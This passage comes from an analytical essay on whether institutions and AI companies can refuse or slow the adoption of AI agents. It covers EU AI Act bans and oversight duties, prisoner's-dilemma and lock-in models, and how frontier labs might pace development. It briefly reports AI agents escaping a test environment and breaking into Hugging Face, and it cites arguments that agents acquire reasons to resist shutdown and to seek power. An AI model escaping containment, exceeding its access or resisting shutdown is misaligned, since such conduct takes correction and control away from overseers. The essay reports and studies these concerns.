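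Stark also cites a more convincing mechanism from Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog (the co-author of *How AI Destroys Institutions*). A state can follow almost anyone because people can't easily hide or change their faces, governments already hold photographs with names attached, and cameras are cheap and widespread. A more accurate facial recognition system does this better, so improving the design can make the harm worse. In such a case, limiting adoption clearly does more to reduce the harm than changing the design.

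Some people favor regulating facial recognition over banning it because they want the police to be able to find a missing child, as The Ploughshares Monitor's *The "plutonium of AI"* (2019) mentions. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (2019) also looks to regulation, along with companies' own principles, and notes that Microsoft reportedly turned down a police project. But searching a city's cameras for a missing child takes much the same equipment as searching them for a protester. Once a city has installed that equipment, people's protection depends on the police following the rules every day. A ban avoids that risk, but the police may take longer to find some missing children.

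The plutonium comparison fits AI agents less well because they have no single operation comparable to measuring a face. Stark also quotes a more modest rule from Sebastian Benthall, that nobody should build a machine-learning system for a class of decisions if a better system without machine learning already exists. By this rule, the benefits office should use an ordinary program to add up wages. The alternative for judging a letter about a dying mother is a caseworker, and whether the caseworker is better depends partly on how many other letters they have to read that day.

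### Systems that answer questions and don't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, favors powerful AI that isn't built as agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so that it reliably avoids unwanted behavior. Almost any goal can give an agent reasons to avoid being switched off and to gain power, since both would help it succeed. Bengio and his colleagues invoke the precautionary principle because losing control of such agents could be catastrophic and nobody knows how likely it is.

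"Scientist AI," a proposed alternative to autonomous agents, would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Training would not reward the system for anything its answers cause in the world. But a prediction can still change events, as when a forecast affects an election, so people could ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist.

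In the benefits office, such a system might give a caseworker an 85% probability that a claimant's excuse is genuine, and she would then decide. This would remove the agent's unreviewed discretion, but the office would lose much of the time the agent saved. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to check agents, though somebody would still have to choose how much risk to allow. If the office set a limit of 5%, it would block an agent from stopping a payment when the system estimated a 12% chance that the family was entitled to it.

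Bengio and colleagues concede that many human tasks require agency, which is the most obvious objection to their plan. A system that only answers questions can't track down a missing payslip, and many customers pay for AI so that they don't have to do such tasks themselves.

It may also be easy to turn the system into an agent. Engineers could ask a Scientist AI which step would be most likely to settle a claim, carry out that step automatically, and ask again. A non-agentic design could make AI safer, but only as long as people chose not to run it in such a loop. The proposal is also a research plan, so an office can't count it as an available design until somebody has built a working version.

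This argument for refusing agents depends on alignment being unsolved, and most of it would no longer apply if developers learned to give agents exactly the intended goals. Until then, Bengio and colleagues suggest making agents safer by giving them narrow knowledge, fewer possible actions and short planning horizons. The benefits office can already do at least the last two.

### Bans and oversight in European law

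Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans certain practices outright. Article 14 allows "high-risk" systems but requires that they be designed so people can oversee them. An agent that decides housing claims would almost certainly be high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the banned practices as violating fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature," which sounds much like Winner's argument. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the original proposal banned manipulation through subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, some kinds of social scoring, and some live facial recognition by police in public places. Legislators later added restrictions on emotion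 recognition, facial recognition databases, and predictions that particular people will commit crimes. Many of the bans have conditions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people, the exception that Stark's critics wanted.

| | Article 5 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Nobody may sell or use AI for the listed practices | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
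| When it applies | Since February 2, 2025, with two new bans since December 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Who can change the list of practices or uses | Only legislators | The Commission, within areas that legislators have set |

These dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for Article 14, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. In December 2026, the bans apply but the oversight requirement is not yet in force. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

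Public authorities may have even longer. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives a deadline of August 2, 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use when the rules begin to apply. A European office that adopted an agent in 2027 might therefore run it for about three years before having to comply, and by then the office would have arranged its staff and budget around the agent.

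There is little evidence yet of how well the bans work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action. The Commission gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

The two newest bans, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, show that a ban can also depend on design. A company may not supply a system intended to make such material, but a general image generator that could foreseeably make it is banned only if it lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists training a model to refuse as one possible safeguard, so alignment training can determine whether a product is legal.

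The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the oversight rule. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, which is a small adoption decision within a rule about design. However, the article requires the *ability* to intervene, and an office could have this while nobody weighed most of its refusals. (EU data protection law separately restricts important decisions made entirely by machines, with exceptions.)

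Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can exempt the police and border control. The legislators could have required a similar review of benefit refusals. With the earlier invented figures, two independent reviews of every refusal would bring the average cost to $2 + 0.3 × 2 × $30 = $20 per claim.

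Valente objects that Article 14 assumes a person reviews the AI's recommendation before anything happens, while an agent acts first. This is a real risk, since a stop button can't restore a payment the agent has already cancelled. But the article also requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy, so regulators could read it as requiring approval before serious actions.

A ban is better when design can't remove most of the harm and the benefit is small, since inspectors don't have to examine each product's design. An oversight rule is better when design can remove most of the harm. A benefits agent falls somewhere between these two cases, and neither article settles whether a particular office should use one.

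### Who decides

The head of the office, or whoever controls the budget, usually decides whether to adopt a system. From December 2027, the AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, a public body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect, what could go wrong, and how people can complain. It must then notify a regulator of the results. These questions cover much of what "degrees of adoption" means, but the article doesn't require an office to give up the system if the assessment is bad.

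Claimants have no guaranteed part in the assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory note to the Act, says only that public bodies "could" involve representatives of the people affected. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) summarizes the other duties of organizations that use high-risk AI, including informing individuals and informing or consulting workers. Caseworkers might therefore get to comment on the agent before the office starts using it, while claimants would only be told that it is in use.

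A customer who dislikes a bank's agent can try another bank, but a claimant has only one benefits office. The office could give her a choice by letting her ask for a caseworker from the start. If 10% of claimants did so, the average cost would be 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $30 = $4.80 per claim, just within the $5 budget. The office would also learn from how many people asked. But this option protects only the people who know about it, and no individual claimant can stop the office from laying off most of its caseworkers.

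People need a say as a group in decisions like that. In 2019, San Francisco's legislators banned city agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition, and Oakland and Somerville soon passed similar bans. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that deciding whether such a system is legitimate amounts to deciding what kind of society people want. An elected body is better suited to make that decision than a purchasing department, though it may still neglect claimants, who are a minority of voters and often poor. A city could also give claimants' representatives the right to see the results of a trial and get a public answer to their objections before the office renews the contract.

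If the agent pays out in two days and the caseworkers take six weeks, many claimants who are behind on their rent will want the agent, and they may care more about a quick appeal than about who made the first decision. The office should ask them, and the people whose claims it has refused, before it signs anything.

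## Whether adopters are free to refuse

Suppose the benefits office asks its claimants who should decide claims, and most want caseworkers to keep doing it. The head of the office may reply that the office has no choice, because every other office is buying agents. Company directors make the same argument about their competitors, and governments make it about China. A company or a country could be right that it has no choice even if the office is wrong, because refusing has very different consequences for each.

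### How competition spreads a technology

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism. In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) reviewed 60 references to it, 20 from each of three leading journals, and argued that the ideas behind it deserve more respect. Some of these ideas are about how far technology develops independently of what people want, and others are about how far it shapes society. A person can accept one kind without the other. For example, someone can accept Winner's claim that the atom bomb needs a rigid chain of command, which is about how technology shapes society, and still think that nobody had to build the bomb.

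Dafoe thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right, mainly because they study different scales. Pinch and Bijker looked closely at one product, the bicycle, and found disputes and chance events in its history. Someone who compares whole countries over several centuries will see fewer chance events and will notice that nearly every army ended up with guns.

Dafoe proposes that this happens through "military–economic adaptationism," which works rather like natural selection. People try many machines and ways of organizing work around them, and some of these make a group richer or better at fighting. Groups that adopt them outsell or conquer the others, unless the others adopt them too. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result and most people dislike it.

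If this is right, people should be freer to refuse a technology where competition is weak. Japan is the standard example. Its armies used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century, but after the Tokugawa rulers ended the civil wars and shut out most foreigners, they tightly restricted gunmaking. Historians disagree about how far Japan gave up guns, since many villages kept them to scare animals off the crops. The rulers could safely keep these restrictions for over two hundred years, but Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

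The benefits office is closer to Tokugawa Japan than to an army at war, because rivals put little pressure on it to adopt new technology. Its claimants can't go to a faster office in the next town, and it won't go bankrupt if it keeps its caseworkers. A ministry that compares costs per claim may press the office to adopt agents, but the ministry can change that policy.

### Two insurers

Private insurers are less free to refuse than the office is, because their customers can leave. Suppose two insurers each decide whether to let AI agents settle claims. Agents are cheaper, so if only one insurer adopts them, it can cut its prices and take the other's customers. If both adopt them, prices fall, neither gains customers, and both face angry policyholders. The table gives invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with insurer A's profit first.

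| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A earns 4 by adopting and 3 by holding back. If B adopts, A earns 2 by adopting and 0 by holding back. A therefore earns more by adopting, whichever B chooses, and the same is true for B. So both adopt and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

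Now suppose a regulator charges a penalty of 3 to any insurer that adopts agents. Adopting then pays 4 − 3 = 1 if the other insurer holds back and 2 − 3 = −1 if the other adopts. Holding back still pays 3 and 0, so it is now the better choice in both cases. The penalty frees both insurers to refuse agents, which neither could do before without losing money. Since both now hold back, neither pays the penalty.

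Any penalty greater than 2 is enough if the insurers expect to pay it whenever they adopt. If the regulator catches two adopters in three, a penalty of 3 averages 2 per adopter, and an insurer that expects its rival to adopt no longer has any reason to refuse.

Rivals can sometimes manage without a regulator, since insurers compete every year. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, and adopts for good if the other ever adopts. An insurer that breaks ranks gains 1 this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). If *d* is the chance that the competition continues for another year, holding back pays when

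3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which works out to *d* ≥ ½. This requires each insurer to see what the other is doing. It also requires that a head start not settle the contest, since an insurer that drives its rival out of business in the first year never has to face the punishment.

All this holds only if both insurers are worse off when both adopt. If agents made both richer, the insurers would have no dilemma, even if policyholders suffered. The policyholders would then need a law to protect them and couldn't count on the insurers to ask for it.

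### Lock-in

Refusing may get harder over time, even for an adopter with no competitors. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who choose in turn between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Alfred Marshall had suspected in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start," according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Arthur showed how small, more or less random events early on could decide which technology got that start.

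A simple version of the model could have a country's benefits offices choose, one after another, between keeping caseworkers and using agents. Keeping caseworkers is worth 10 units to an office. Using agents is worth 8 units, plus 1 for every office that has already adopted them. Earlier adoption adds value because the vendor fixes mistakes that other offices found, and banks and payroll companies build connections for the agents.

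| Offices that have already adopted | Value of agents to the next office | Value of caseworkers | Subsidy needed to keep the next office from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | None |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | None (a tie) |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | More than 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 10 | More than 8 |

If nobody interferes, the first office keeps its caseworkers, and so does every office after it. But a vendor could get every office to adopt agents for slightly more than 3 units, by offering the first office a discount of just over 2 units, the second just over 1 and the third a token amount. From the fourth adopter on, every office prefers agents without a discount. A minister who wanted to look modern could have the same effect. If the offices didn't affect one another, such small influences would average out over a hundred offices. Arthur had already pointed out in *On Competing Technologies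 and Historical Small Events* that they may not when there are increasing returns.

Lock-in doesn't have to be bad. In this example, every office from the fourth onward is better off with agents, at least by its own reckoning. But that reckoning may leave out claimants, and offices may never learn how good the alternative could have become. Suppose that casework would have improved by 2 units with each office that invested in it, perhaps through shared training and specialist advisers. The tenth office would then have had caseworkers worth 10 + 2 × 9 = 28 units, instead of agents worth 17. The fourth office had no way to see this when it compared agents worth 11 with caseworkers worth 10.

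Economists have disagreed for decades about how often markets lock in the worse technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the favorite example, the QWERTY keyboard, rests on poor evidence that other layouts are faster. Railway gauges are a better example of how choices spread. *Path dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the railways it connects to use it. Most tracks in the American South were three inches wider than the North's, and a single company could hardly change alone. But in 1886 the southern companies agreed on a date and moved one rail inward on roughly 11,500 miles of track in about two days.

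So an arrangement that no adopter can leave on its own can still be reversible if they all leave together. But moving a rail is easier than rehiring caseworkers who left five years ago, and the southern companies had planned the change for months.

### Deciding before the effects are known

Lock-in would matter less if offices knew from the start what agents would do to them. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become expensive and slow to change. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

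In the benefits example, suppose the agents have a serious fault that takes two years to show up. If a new office adopts them every three months, eight offices will have them by then, and keeping the ninth from adopting will take a subsidy of more than 6 units. If only one office adopts them each year, two will have them, and the third will still find agents and caseworkers equally attractive. Slower adoption lets people learn about the fault while a much smaller subsidy can still prevent further adoption, though claimants elsewhere have to wait longer for quick decisions.

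Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later over ones that depend on a good forecast. For the office, this means making sure some caseworkers stay in practice and keeping records in a form it can read without the vendor.

A slow start reveals little about effects that appear only when adoption is widespread. Two offices using the same agent can discover that it misreads payslips, but not what happens when every office in the country rejects the same claimant, or when bus drivers, clerks and caseworkers all lose their bargaining power within a few years. People have to rely on argument, simulation or experience with other technologies to anticipate these effects.

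### Technologies that people held back

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, disputes the common view that useful technologies always get built in the end. It describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, and says that many of them need much more analysis.

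A list like this can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it works, because nobody has made a matching list of cases where restraint failed. It may also include technologies that weren't worth having. Early electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars at least partly because their batteries were poor, so their decline doesn't show that people can give up a useful technology.

Some well-known successes and failures suggest what makes the difference.

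| Technology | What people agreed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to the riskiest experiments | Laboratories complied until scientists wrote safety rules, which governments later relaxed |
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to cut production | Countries phased out nearly all of them |
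| Poison gas | In 1899 many European states promised not to use shells that spread it | Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, from cylinders instead of shells, and its enemies soon used gas too |
| Biological weapons | A treaty of 1972 banned them | The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built a huge program |
| Battleships | A treaty of 1922 limited their number and size | Navies competed in building large cruisers, and Japan left the system in 1936 |

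The Montreal Protocol did roughly what the regulator does for the two insurers. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that didn't join, which put those countries at a disadvantage. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. The halt in gene splicing was short, few laboratories could do the work, and most of those were publicly funded.

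Stopping the worldwide development of AI agents looks more like the biological weapons case, because agents are useful, many organizations can build them, and they run unseen on ordinary servers. Keeping agents out of a particular use can be much easier. An insurer or benefits office that let agents refuse claims would have trouble hiding it, because it sends letters to thousands of people, its staff would know, and it answers to a regulator. Similarly, San Francisco's police probably could not have kept a citywide facial recognition system secret for years.

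### Slowing down the companies that build AI

Leading AI companies describe their own situation as similar to the insurers' dilemma. In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several of them acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a signed statement, and called on the government to support a global effort.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that by 2026 an extra year or two would be very valuable. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards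 and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators, the part it could do alone.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed on the same day. Six days later, four customers who paid for the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argued that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, subscribers get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

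The plaintiffs have a point about the structure of the problem. If "hold back" in the insurers' table were changed to "keep prices high" and "adopt" to "cut prices," the table would describe a price-fixing cartel. A cartel differs from a safety agreement in who benefits when both firms hold back, and the firms aren't the best judges of that. It is less clear that these companies agreed to anything, since praising an essay on social media falls well short of promising to delay a product.

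Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Without a waiver, companies risk a lawsuit if they slow down together, and a company that lawfully slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

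On September 29 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets voluntary safety standards, including independent audits, and Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, according to a summary of Newsweek's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026).

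A moral promise adds no penalty to the table, so it doesn't by itself change which choice is best for each competitor. The audits could still help, because rivals who compete year after year can hold one another to a promise only if they know who has broken it, and auditors could tell them.

OpenAI made the most far-reaching proposal on November 30. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing one. They want limits even if training succeeds, because a perfectly aligned system that is vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared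 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their reasoning implies that better alignment can't replace a decision about how capable a system to build.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI offers some evidence that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. In September, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment, the company stopped work on its strongest models for a time, which it says came "at a real competitive cost." The pause also shows that a leading company can hold back alone for a while and survive.

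OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a model's error in predicting text. Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to work on shared ones, but warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It covers only pretraining, so a limit on it would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The naval powers made a similar shift in the 1920s, when they stopped building battleships and built the largest cruisers the treaty allowed. Kaplan's objection is a good reason to limit several things at once, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed combining perplexity with other measurements.

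In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced AI in general. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An American law could solve the dilemma among American companies, but not the one between the United States and China. The two countries have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but imposes no penalties.

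Amodei also believes in a "race to the top," in which companies gain by being careful. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the insurers' game, a reward of more than 2 for holding back would work as well as a penalty of more than 2 for adopting. The evidence for such a large reward is thin and consists mostly of Amodei's own account. The wish to attract recruits may persuade a company to publish a risk report but not to delay a model worth billions of dollars.

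Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that Amodei should set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a general slowdown might have suited it commercially. This is a reason to have someone other than the leading company choose the limits, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

### When people call it inevitable

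Karpf also writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses and punishes others. People who say otherwise may be trying to win an argument. If a technology is coming anyway, voters have nothing to decide, which is why scholars have long complained that determinism has an antidemocratic slant. Dotson (2015) extends this complaint to "permissionless innovation," the idea that companies should be free to introduce new technologies without asking permission. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen as saying that believing in determinism has real consequences, whether or not it is true.

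*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable," but a few paragraphs later calls the belief in inevitable doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief." The belief that nobody can stop powerful AI might also be self-fulfilling, particularly if held by the few people who could slow it down.

Whether such a belief can make itself true depends on the payoffs. In the insurers' original game it makes no difference, since adopting pays more whatever each of them expects. But suppose the regulator's penalty is only 1.5. Adopting now pays 2.5 if the rival holds back and 0.5 if it adopts, while holding back still pays 3 and 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, then

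expected profit from holding back = 3*q*

expected profit from adopting = 2.5*q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 2*q*

Holding back is better if *q* is more than one half. An insurer that hears at every conference that all its competitors are about to adopt agents will estimate *q* at less than one half and adopt. Its competitors attended the same conferences, so they will adopt too. If they had all heard instead that the others would hold back, they would have held back, even with the same penalty.

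Arthur found that people's rational expectations about what others will choose can also make lock-in worse. If an office expects three others to adopt the agent soon, it will already count the benefit of using the same agent as them, so the vendor doesn't have to offer the discount.

Dafoe thinks that taking determinism seriously would improve people's ability to shape technology, and the insurers' game supports this. An insurer that would lose its customers if it refused to adopt can't escape that pressure by rejecting determinism. Someone has to change the payoffs first, and a regulator who knows where the pressure comes from can work out how large a penalty to set.

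One way to test the claim that adopters have no choice is to ask what would happen to one that refused. For the benefits office, refusing would mostly mean spending more money. If caseworkers cost $30 a claim and the agent $2, an office with 60,000 claims a year would pay $1.68 million more a year without the agent. If the agent prepared claims and a caseworker weighed every proposed denial, at $11 a claim, the office would pay $540,000 more a year than if the agent decided alone. A legislature might reasonably decline to pay either amount, but it would be making a choice.
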